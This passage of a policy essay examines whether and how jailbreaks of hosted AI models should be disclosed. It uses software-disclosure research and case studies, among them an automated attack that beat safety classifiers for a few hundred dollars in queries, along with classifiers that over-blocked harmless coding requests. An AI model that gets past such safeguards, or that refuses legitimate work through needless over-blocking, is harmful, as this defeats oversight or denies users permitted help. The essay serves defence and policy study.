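Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, also used honeypots, which are decoy computers. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so any attempt to get into one is probably an attack. The team recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They looked for attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from a public index and found attacks on only 44.

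The team estimated the effect of publication by comparing changes in attacks on published, unpatched flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret. Publication appeared to add 0.74 attacks per computer per day, but that figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, and the paper records this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the effect to about 0.25, and even that depends entirely on the first comparison, when attacks on secret flaws happened to drop from 2.38 a day to 0.11.

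In a regression that accounted for lasting differences between flaws, the estimated effect of publication was only 0.11 additional attacks a day. The estimates for patches also varied between models. Patching a published flaw cut attacks by 0.48 a day in the simple comparison, which contains the same error, but raised them by 0.17 a day in the regression. In a third model, which also accounted for time, patches prevented about 31 attacks a day, although the honeypots recorded an average of less than one. The study is weak evidence that publication increases attacks, and it can't establish by how much.

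Arora and colleagues found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published if there was no patch, but only 16 days after if there was one. They concluded that patches help attackers work out how to exploit a flaw, which Rescorla had heard as a rumour. Vendors may also have been quicker to patch the flaws that attackers found most attractive, which would produce the same pattern.

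### Faster fixes and earlier attacks

Full disclosure was supposed to make vendors act, and there is some evidence that it does. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work in which two of them and other researchers used records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database and concluded that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. They also cite a study by Telang and Wattal in which software companies lost market value when flaws in their products became public. Such losses give vendors a financial reason to care. These findings don't contradict Rescorla's complaint about the lack of evidence, because he was asking whether embarrassment makes vendors write safer software, and a company can patch quickly while writing code as carelessly as before.

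The obvious compromise between secrecy and instant disclosure is a private report with a deadline. Arora and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Arora, Telang and Xu in which neither extreme was best, and a shorter wait before publication could push vendors to deliver patches on time. But Bilge and Dumitras note that two groups using game theory reached opposite conclusions about whether patches would promptly follow disclosure.

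In a 2015 study, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare security flaws that their finders published immediately with flaws first reported privately. Attacks on the immediately published flaws started sooner and spread further among the firms, but also ended sooner. The total number of attacks was about the same. They summarise the study in a post for LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog.

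Ransbotham and Mitra infer that full disclosure prompted firms to protect themselves earlier, and that attackers then moved to other flaws. The people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them, so the fully disclosed flaws may have differed from the rest in other ways. Firms that run intrusion detection systems probably also react faster than most.

If their explanation is right, full disclosure is less useful for jailbreaks of hosted models. It helped because firms installed patches and other defences sooner, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. Publishing a working jailbreak would still give attackers an early start, and the only benefit would be that the developer might fix it sooner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Researchers could use those figures to test whether publication,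 or the threat of it, makes AI developers fix jailbreaks faster.

### How jailbreak prompts spread

In the first year after ChatGPT's release, people shared jailbreaks openly. Shen and colleagues, in *Do Anything Now* (2023), tracked groups of related prompts across online platforms. Most groups started on Reddit or the chat service Discord and then spread. They usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. After September 2023, more groups appeared on websites, which the researchers attributed to sites that collect prompts. Some people had also begun to offer jailbreak prompts packaged with a language model as a service, so customers didn't need to know how to jailbreak a model.

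One of the best-known collections was JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), people submitted prompts, the site published them after a brief check, and registered users voted on whether they worked. The site ranked prompts by net votes, and users could change their votes, so a prompt that stopped working could drop down the list. A ranking like this removes most of the searching for attackers who rely on other people's jailbreaks. Developers can read it just as easily, so a private report of the top prompt would have given an attentive developer no new information.

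Groups of jailbreak prompts that began on Discord took longer to reach other platforms. One took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the comments and found users asking each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

These users evidently thought they had something to lose, since they would have had little reason to protect a working prompt from being fixed if they could replace it without effort. People who deal in secret software flaws behave similarly. Bilge and Dumitras report prices of up to $250,000, with some buyers paying in instalments that depend on the flaw remaining unpatched. They also report that the attackers who broke into the security company RSA in 2011 sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it used became public, apparently to get as much use out of it as they could.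 This behaviour is evidence that fixes make attackers' work harder, though it doesn't prove that jailbreaks are scarce, since a Discord user may only have wanted to avoid an afternoon's work.

More recent data suggest that copying a prompt word for word seldom works. In *PrompTrend* (2025), 42.9% of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord. Those from Discord succeeded in 2.8% of tests, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. *PrompTrend* links Discord's higher success rate to the conversational, psychological strategies its users develop. Discord prompts may also succeed more often because they are newer and developers have had less time to block them.

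An attacker who copies recommended prompts will do better than the average. The average can also include a few prompts that work nearly every time, and those are the ones people share.

### Reports of real misuse

Most people who trade jailbreak prompts online probably never try to hurt anyone. There is much less evidence about those who do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention two cases. The terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Russian cybercriminals have also reportedly used jailbreaks in their attacks.

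Both accounts are second-hand in their essay, which argues for better reporting channels, and should be treated as allegations. Even if both are accurate, they don't show how much publication matters, because the essay doesn't identify the source of the jailbreaks. Boko Haram's trainers could be teaching prompts they found on a public website, methods they worked out themselves, or something they bought. The word "training" suggests that many people are copying one person's technique, but they could be learning it from a trainer who had never read a published jailbreak.

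It would also help to know how many misusers run open-weight models with the safeguards removed and so need no jailbreak. Developers of hosted models have no record of what those people do, so their records will tend to overstate the share of misuse that depends on jailbreaks.

### Copyists and skilled attackers

Arora and colleagues built the difference between skilled programmers and "script kiddies", who run other people's attack code, into a simple model. Let *C* be what it costs an attacker to develop or obtain a working exploit. The attacker can then launch up to *K* attacks, each costing *c*, against computers chosen at random. A share *n* of all computers has the flaw, a share *θ* of those has been patched, and each successful attack is worth *ρ*. Attacking pays only if

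*C* < *K* × (*ρn*(1 − *θ*) − *c*).

The right-hand side is the attacker's total gain before subtracting the cost of the exploit. Suppose it is $500. A skilled attacker who can write the exploit in an afternoon, at a cost of $100, will attack whether or not anyone publishes it, though publication saves them that $100. An unskilled attacker who would have to spend $5,000 learning to write it will attack only after publication, when *C* falls to almost nothing.

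A patch raises *θ*, on the other side of the inequality. In ordinary software *θ* rises slowly, and 58% of the antivirus signatures that Bilge and Dumitras linked to their 18 flaws were still detecting attacks when they wrote their paper. For a hosted model, a fix raises *θ* from 0 to 1 almost at once for the prompts it blocks. Attackers then gain nothing by copying those prompts, even if copying takes no effort.

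Skilled attackers also copy published jailbreaks when it saves them time, as the UK AI Security Institute's expert did with the earlier of its two systems. But they can also take the idea behind a jailbreak and write new prompts. FAR.AI's tester did this, and most of the resulting combinations worked on Grok 4.5. The low success rates in *PrompTrend* come from different models and a different test, so the gap between the two sets of results doesn't measure skill. But it does suggest that copying an idea can work much better than copying the wording, and that blocking the wording mainly stops people who can only copy it.

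Automation is narrowing the difference between publishing a description of an attack and publishing its code. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) automatically turned 30 published attacks into working code, in an average of 28 minutes each. For eight of the attacks, they used no official code. A researcher who publishes a full description but withholds the code can no longer assume that only experts can use the attack. Leaving out the details that make the attack work offers more protection, but it makes the result harder for other researchers to check.

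### Searching old records

Bilge and Dumitras showed how to find some of the misuse that went unnoticed at the time. A developer that keeps records of conversations for long enough could do the same with jailbreaks. After each report, it could search for earlier uses of the technique and count how many accounts had found it before the reporter did. Over many reports, this would give a rough estimate of *r*, the chance of rediscovery in Rescorla's model, which is now mostly guesswork for jailbreaks. The estimate would be too low if attackers had disguised the technique in ways the search didn't recognise, and it would cover only the kinds of jailbreak that people report.

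It is hard to know what attackers would have done if nobody had published anything. A developer could count the accounts that tried a published technique, but some of them would otherwise have used another one. It would be better to compare the total number of harmful answers obtained by any method before and after publication. If the published technique became popular but the total stayed the same, attackers probably just switched to it. If the total rose, publication probably brought in new attackers or made existing ones more successful. The comparison would work best if the developer hadn't changed its safeguards or released a new model in the same weeks, and it would still miss anyone who tried the technique on another company's model.

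## Five disclosures and what followed

Developers handle most jailbreak reports in private, so outsiders seldom learn what the reports achieved. Five cases between 2023 and 2026 became public, at least in part. Their outcomes depended heavily on factors that classifier experiments leave out, such as whom the finder told and whether anyone replied.

### Blocked strings, open method

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described an automated way to generate strings of text that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They generated the strings with open-weight models, but some also worked on hosted ones. They warned the main developers before publishing, then released their code with the paper.

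That August, WIRED reported that the developers had blocked the paper's example strings but had found no general defence. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said the team had thousands more. Since anyone could now run the code, the fix helped only against people who copied strings from the paper.

Stronger protection came later, from other work. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, write that no earlier automated attack they knew of, including the 2023 method, had produced a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers or the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5. Most of those attacks weren't designed to beat classifiers, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the best protection against the 2023 method still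 seems to be a kind of safeguard that Anthropic announced about 18 months after the method was published.

### Six weeks' notice and no patch

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published an attack that got through both the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5's input classifier. The attack is automated, so someone who has built it doesn't need to be good at writing prompts that fool classifiers. The team tested it in November 2025 on questions about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries for Claude's classifiers, and cost about $210 and took about 800,000 queries for GPT-5's. The team graded answers by whether they contained specific technical details. With the jailbreak and some simple follow-up prompting, average scores rose from zero to 68% for Claude and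 75.6% for GPT-5.

Those prices don't include most of the work. AISI spent months developing the attack and used a separate human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals. It also ran the tests on accounts exempt from bans.

AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing, so by mid-January. Both reproduced it with AISI's help. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the post announcing the work, both have since developed defences specific to the attack. AISI calls these mitigations and doesn't claim that they stop it. AISI thinks the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers, so developers can't patch it as a one-off flaw, and improving the classifiers may not help much.

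The published paper explains the general idea but leaves out the working jailbreaks, the code and some details of the method. To check whether this was enough to prevent replication, AISI watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the paper, and concluded that they would need to do substantial further research. Even with AISI's assistance, a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it. This is better evidence than most researchers offer for the claim that they have left out the dangerous parts. The protection may not last, though, since *Jailbreak Foundry* has already automated the step from published attack to working code for 30 simpler attacks.

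Davies and colleagues give three reasons for publishing. The first is that people who rely on classifiers for other purposes also need to know about the weakness. The second is that the idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring it already, or, in Rescorla's terms, that *r* is high. They offer no evidence for this, and the months of work AISI needed suggest that few attackers would succeed soon. The third reason, that the paper gives defenders something to do, is stronger.

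The advice is to monitor traffic in batches. A classifier that checks each request alone treats an attacker's 600,000th attempt the same as the first, but a system that checks many requests together can detect someone who repeatedly triggers the classifier. Suppose half of the 660,000 queries are blocked and the developer bans an account after 100 blocked requests. The attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. At $3 per account, they would cost $9,900, or 30 times the price of the queries.

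Monitoring of this kind makes searching for a jailbreak harder but doesn't remove the weakness. It works less well once the search is over, because a finished jailbreak doesn't set off the classifier. Somebody who buys one leaves no trail of blocked requests, and the developer has to find and block that jailbreak separately.

### What an embargo does without a patch

Publishing a software flaw on day 45 is safer than publishing it on day 1 because a patch usually exists by then. Without a patch, waiting only postpones the damage from attacks that follow publication (*P*), unless something else reduces that damage in the meantime.

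Two things may have reduced it in AISI's case. The companies had time to start building partial defences, and AISI cut down what it published. Only the first depended on an embargo, since AISI could have tested a redacted paper on engineers without telling either company. The companies may not have had much time. AISI gave them at least six weeks' notice, but if reproducing the attack took several weeks, six weeks left little room to build and test a defence before the paper appeared.

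A patch also gives the finder a clear point at which to stop waiting. Without one, the developer can always ask for another month, and the finder has no obvious point at which to refuse. CERT/CC's rule of publishing on schedule whether or not a patch exists suits this situation well. The finder can base the date on how long the developer needs to reproduce the attack, add monitoring and warn its staff, and then publish without the most useful details.

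The choice of whom to tell matters more when many products share a weakness. Davies and colleagues told the companies whose systems they had tested. The embargo gave no notice to other developers with similar classifiers, although the same idea might work against them. By CERT/CC's illustrative odds, telling ten developers would carry about a 1% risk of a leak. That seems a small risk to take to give the rest of the industry the same six weeks, though a developer with weak safeguards might have had nothing ready to improve.

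If the developer of a hosted model can't patch a weakness, its only other option is to take the model offline. In June 2026, the US government in effect forced Anthropic to do this over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

### Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. The same day, it released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and had set Fable 5's classifiers so strictly that they blocked more harmless requests than those on any previous model. Researchers at Amazon still found a way past them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

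| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive reportedly phones senior US officials |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
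| July 1 | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone. AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a newsletter article, describes the order as the first export control aimed at a specific AI model.

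### How the report reached the government

Press reports agree that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took the findings to the government himself. He called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about them. The newsletter AI Central dates the calls to the evening of June 11 and reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that day or the next. It doesn't say what those companies reported.

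It is less clear who started the exchange. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon told Fortune that governments often seek its advice on security risks, but declined to discuss details. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak. These accounts could all be true if officials asked for general impressions and Amazon offered the jailbreak in reply.

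Amazon reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. If so, the disclosure began in the normal way, with the finder telling the company that could fix the flaw. But the model had been public for only three days when the government acted, so Anthropic had at most about three days to respond to a finding about the released version. Anthropic's own policy for bugs in other people's software allows seven days even when attackers are exploiting a critical flaw.

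Amazon was also an unusual finder. It is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, and it sells competing AI models. IBTimes UK puts Amazon's commitment to Anthropic at $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow. These interests conflict, since an investor loses when a product goes offline and a competitor may gain. That conflict is a reason to want a coordinator with no stake in either company, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

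Accounts of the following day conflict. Financial Express, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to remove it and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". Amodei reportedly argued in calls with officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass.

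The 24-hour and 90-minute figures could both be right if the two sides began discussing the jailbreak on Thursday evening and Anthropic received an ultimatum on Friday afternoon. Sacks's charge is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Training and testing a new classifier normally takes longer than a day, so a demand to fix the problem at once may in practice have been a demand to withdraw the model. Most of these details come from unnamed officials or people close to one side.

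### How serious the jailbreak was

After the suspension, Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic describes as less capable than Fable 5, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

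This is good evidence that nobody needed Fable 5 for the tasks in the report, but weaker evidence about what else the same prompts might have produced. If Amazon's researchers tried only fairly easy targets, weaker models would match the results even if the jailbreak would also have worked on harder targets where Fable 5 had an advantage. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and at the end of June it still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders would need the report and the test results to check its claims.

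Some independent experts thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*, she preferred "Defense Oriented Prompting" to "jailbreak". If a jailbreak is any way past a model's safeguards, Amazon did find one, because Anthropic had meant its classifiers to block such requests. But her point is about severity, since defenders ask for this kind of help every day.

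The government may have had another reason for concern. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak. If they were right, the jailbreak was rediscovered within days, which would justify acting much faster than usual. But Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said that officials had never raised the suspicion with the company, and that the company blocks access from inside China.

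Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop developers from releasing new models if governments applied the same standard to every company. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it repeated that making any AI model fully robust against jailbreaks is "probably impossible". It expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones.

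If perfect safeguards are impossible, a government can't sensibly withdraw a model just because somebody has found a jailbreak. But a developer could make the same argument about a jailbreak that gave thousands of people working attack tools, so the argument doesn't show that this one was minor. The two sides had no agreed way to rate its severity, and Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

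### What the new classifier achieved

The new classifier misses the reported technique in under 1% of cases. Anthropic says that in those cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When Anthropic blocks a request to Fable 5, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so an attacker could get much the same help from it unless its safeguards stopped the request. Kimi K2.7 could do these tasks too, and AI Central reports that its developer, Moonshot AI, had released a coding version under a permissive licence within a day of the export controls. No government order could recall the released copies. For the tasks in Amazon's report, attackers could therefore switch models easily, both during the suspension and after it.

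The new classifier flags more of legitimate users' harmless coding requests, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* that users had complained about Fable 5's caution before the change.

On Anthropic's account of the severity, the fix doesn't look worthwhile. The earlier condition for a worthwhile private report was *r* × (*Q* + *P*) > *l* × *P* + *F*, where *Q* and *P* count only damage that attackers couldn't have done by other means. If weaker models gave the same help, the left side was close to zero, while *F*, the drawbacks of the fix, included every extra false alarm. The fix makes more sense if Amazon's prompts would have worked on harder targets. It also helped end a 19-day suspension, and ending that was very valuable to Anthropic and its customers, whatever the fix did for security.

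The government's testers may have agreed that the original safeguards were adequate. According to Anthropic's summary, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't say whether they tested the old ones before or after the order.

Anthropic's blocking of the jailbreak was only one reason the controls ended. The government let some organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again on June 26, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited "significant progress" in negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards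 than Fable 5, so officials evidently considered who would use a model as well as how easily someone could jailbreak it.

The effect of a quiet report is hard to judge. Anthropic considered the behaviour borderline and mostly harmless, so it might reasonably have left this jailbreak open to avoid the false alarms. Or it might have fixed it in the same three weeks without taking the model offline. The episode led Anthropic to promise to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. Anthropic has also opened a public reporting programme for Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's relative openness to outside pressure.

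### A jailbreak that its finder kept to himself

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing his results, also claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June. He posted what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model, along with examples that other people could judge for themselves. Anthropic replied that the examples didn't show a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

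On July 24, Pliny announced that he was withholding a universal jailbreak that he thought might be impossible to patch fully. He may be right, but outsiders can't test the claim from an announcement like this. Even if the jailbreak can't be fully patched, it may be possible to make it harder to use, as the companies did with the attack that AISI said couldn't simply be patched.

Withholding a jailbreak from the public is compatible with coordinated disclosure if the finder has told the developer. If he hasn't, withholding it is permanent secrecy, and announcing that it exists may make others search harder for it.

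Secrecy also becomes less useful as time passes. If there is a 2% chance each week that an attacker independently finds the same jailbreak, the chance that this has happened is about 11% after six weeks and 65% after a year. A finder who doubts that a fix is possible still has reason to tell the developer, who can search its records for earlier uses of the technique, watch for new ones and take the weakness into account before releasing the next model.

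A finder can support such a claim without publishing the prompt. He could demonstrate the jailbreak to a body such as AISI, which would choose the questions and report how many the model answered. A confirmed result would help governments and customers far more than the announcement alone, and would protect the finder from accusations of exaggeration.

### Mindgard's emails to Moonshot

Coordinated disclosure can also stall because the developer doesn't reply. In July 2026, Mindgard, a British AI security testing company, found that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to Aliyeva's *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations*, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again about a week later. Mindgard received no reply and went public. The two companies made contact only after the BBC asked Moonshot about the findings.

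Vallance (2026), in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, reported the case for the BBC on September 29, 64 days after the first email. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review, was discussing the findings with Mindgard, and welcomed outside testing. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that a jailbroken model would talk about any topic and even volunteer harmful ideas. If so, the jailbreak would be universal. But Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* points out that the researchers didn't establish whether the models' answers about biological weapons or assassinations would work.

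The two unanswered emails may have gone to the wrong person or a spam folder, so Moonshot didn't necessarily ignore the warning. CERT/CC exists partly to deal with this problem. Under Anthropic's policy for software bugs, an outside coordinator would have become involved on August 26, after 30 days of silence. Instead, a journalist did part of a coordinator's job, and the public learned of the problem at about the time Moonshot began to discuss it.

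Even a prompt reply might have come too late for Moonshot's K3. Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and planned to make its weights available by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mindgard sent its first email on July 27. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* confirms that Moonshot released the full weights. Once people had downloaded them, Moonshot could improve only the version on its own servers and its later models. A report sent a week earlier would have given Moonshot the choice of delaying the release.

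Part of what Mindgard found may be easier to fix. It warned that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the computers connected to the model and reach the internet from them. If those computers belong to Moonshot, the company can restrict what the model can do on them, even if the jailbreak still works. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy has to set those limits themselves.

Moonshot's later models have remained easy to jailbreak. On November 9, 2026, 15 weeks after Mindgard's first email, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when they used a single reusable jailbreak. The two teams may have used different techniques, so the result doesn't show whether Moonshot had fixed what Mindgard reported, but it does show that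 any fix fell well short of a general defence.

### What the private periods produced

| Finder | Private notice | What the developer did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Before publication | Blocked the published strings | The method for generating more |
| AISI | At least six weeks | Built partial defences against the attack | The underlying weakness of classifiers |
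| Amazon | Reportedly a few days at most | Blocked the technique in over 99% of cases | Other jailbreaks, and the same help from other models |
| Pliny | Unknown | Unknown | The jailbreak, if it works as claimed |
| Mindgard | 64 days before the BBC's report | Began a review after the BBC's inquiry | Downloaded copies, and probably much else |

Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 is the clearest fix among these cases, but it came after the government had intervened and covered only what Amazon reported. None of the private periods is known to have produced a defence against a whole class of jailbreaks. AISI's period came closest, because batch monitoring could catch other automated attacks that need huge numbers of queries.

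The length of the private period explains little about how companies responded. Moonshot had the longest documented notice and announced nothing until the BBC called. AISI got a response from both companies in less time, probably because it had already worked with them and could help their staff reproduce the attack. A finder without such contacts may need a coordinator more than a longer deadline.

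These cases can't be assumed to be typical, though. A finder who gets no answer has more reason to call a journalist than one whose report leads to a quick fix. AISI has worked privately with Anthropic and OpenAI for some time to find and fix vulnerabilities, and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* points to summaries the companies have published. By February 2026, AISI's red team had been testing companies' safeguards for two years, so its private reports must greatly outnumber the ones the public can follow in detail, and some of them probably led to better fixes than any of these five.

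Unpublicized failures are also missing from the record. Some finders give up after an unanswered email, and others sign agreements that bar them from saying a developer never fixed what they reported. So the five cases can't show how often coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks works, or even whether the public record makes it look better or worse than it is.

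## Reporting rules, severity scales and proposals for reform

Mindgard emailed Moonshot twice and got no answer, while AISI already worked with the relevant staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts, so they depend on whatever reporting rules the developer has published.

### What AI companies agree to look at

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the rules for reporting flaws at 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner. To find each company's policy, they searched bug bounty platforms, the web, and the standard file where websites list a security contact. They found no channel for reporting flaws of any kind at 96 companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and the rest took reports without paying or gave only an email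 address.

The team read the 168 policies it had found and counted 48 companies that addressed AI flaws. (The categories later in the paper imply 53.) It divided the relevant passages into 422 pieces and labelled each by topic. Two of the researchers separately labelled the same 100 randomly chosen pieces and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One of them then labelled the rest.

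Jailbreaks came up only 11 times in all those policies. If each mention came from a different company, the 264 companies divide like this:

| Position on jailbreaks | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts reports of them | 3 | 1% |
| Excludes them | 8 | 3% |
| Has a reporting channel but doesn't mention them | 157 | 59% |
| Has no reporting channel | 96 | 36% |

A company whose policy doesn't mention jailbreaks may still act on a report. The coding tool company Cursor didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it patched one that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Ten companies also ran private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. The survey stops in August 2025, and the conference poster *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) repeats its headline figures without updating them.

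Companies were much more willing to accept reports of prompt injection than of jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Ten companies accepted reports of it and four excluded them. The victim is usually the user, whose files or account the attacker wants, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because one only "impacts a user's own session". Whether an attack affects anyone else is a sensible test for a stolen password, but not for instructions to make a chemical weapon, which endanger people outside the session.

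Google also wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI argued that problems with a model's security aren't standalone flaws that somebody can fix directly. Both are versions of the argument that new jailbreaks can always be found, but few companies used it. When Piao and colleagues counted the reasons for excluding AI flaws of any kind, only two companies said a patch wasn't possible. Eight wanted more evidence of harm, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem couldn't be reproduced reliably.

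### Terms at the leading developers

The terms had changed by August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave described what the leading American developers offered. OpenAI, for example, was now running a bounty for jailbreaks that obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, despite its earlier argument.

| Developer and programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Paid? | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other developers? |
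|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN bounty | CBRN, from approved applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Cyber, from anyone | No | Yes, after coordinating the timing | Yes |
| OpenAI, CBRN bounty | CBRN, from approved applicants | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent | Unclear |
| Google | None, though users can flag an answer | No | Not covered | Not covered |
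| Meta | None | No | Not covered | Not covered |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | None in its bounty, which refers people to an email address | No | Not covered | Not covered |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the SpaceXAI address evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted signs that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal form that comes with no promise of action. Neither tool lets the user explain the method used to get the answer, which a developer would need to know to train a classifier against it.

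Piao and colleagues place Google among the nine companies that do most to support reports of AI flaws. Google earned this with detailed rules and separate channels for flaws other than jailbreaks, so a company's general attitude to AI reports is a poor guide to how it treats jailbreaks. The risk assessment grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is also a poor guide. Google DeepMind got a C+, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, which do accept some jailbreak reports. The grade also covers much else, including how broadly a company tests its own models.

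Google argues that jailbreaks take years of work across several fields to fix, which might justify a slow response to a report but doesn't show that Google is better off without it. Even without fixing the underlying weakness, Google could train a classifier on the technique, as Peng and colleagues did from one example, or search its records for people already using it. A more practical objection is that staff might spend their days reading variations on the same trick if anyone could send in any reworded prompt. Google could avoid most of that work by accepting only universal jailbreaks, or only those that obtain help with the most dangerous requests.

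### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their CBRN bounties to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The case for an NDA is strong until the jailbreak is fixed. A working universal jailbreak for biological weapons would help people who could never have found it themselves, and an impatient or attention-seeking finder could quickly publish it.

There is less reason to keep a jailbreak confidential after a fix, but some reason remains because the same prompt may still work on another company's model or on downloaded copies that nobody can update. Anthropic's confidentiality terms cover resolved jailbreaks too, and OpenAI's cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". These terms also make it unclear whether the finder may warn other companies, which most need to know if the jailbreak still works on their models.

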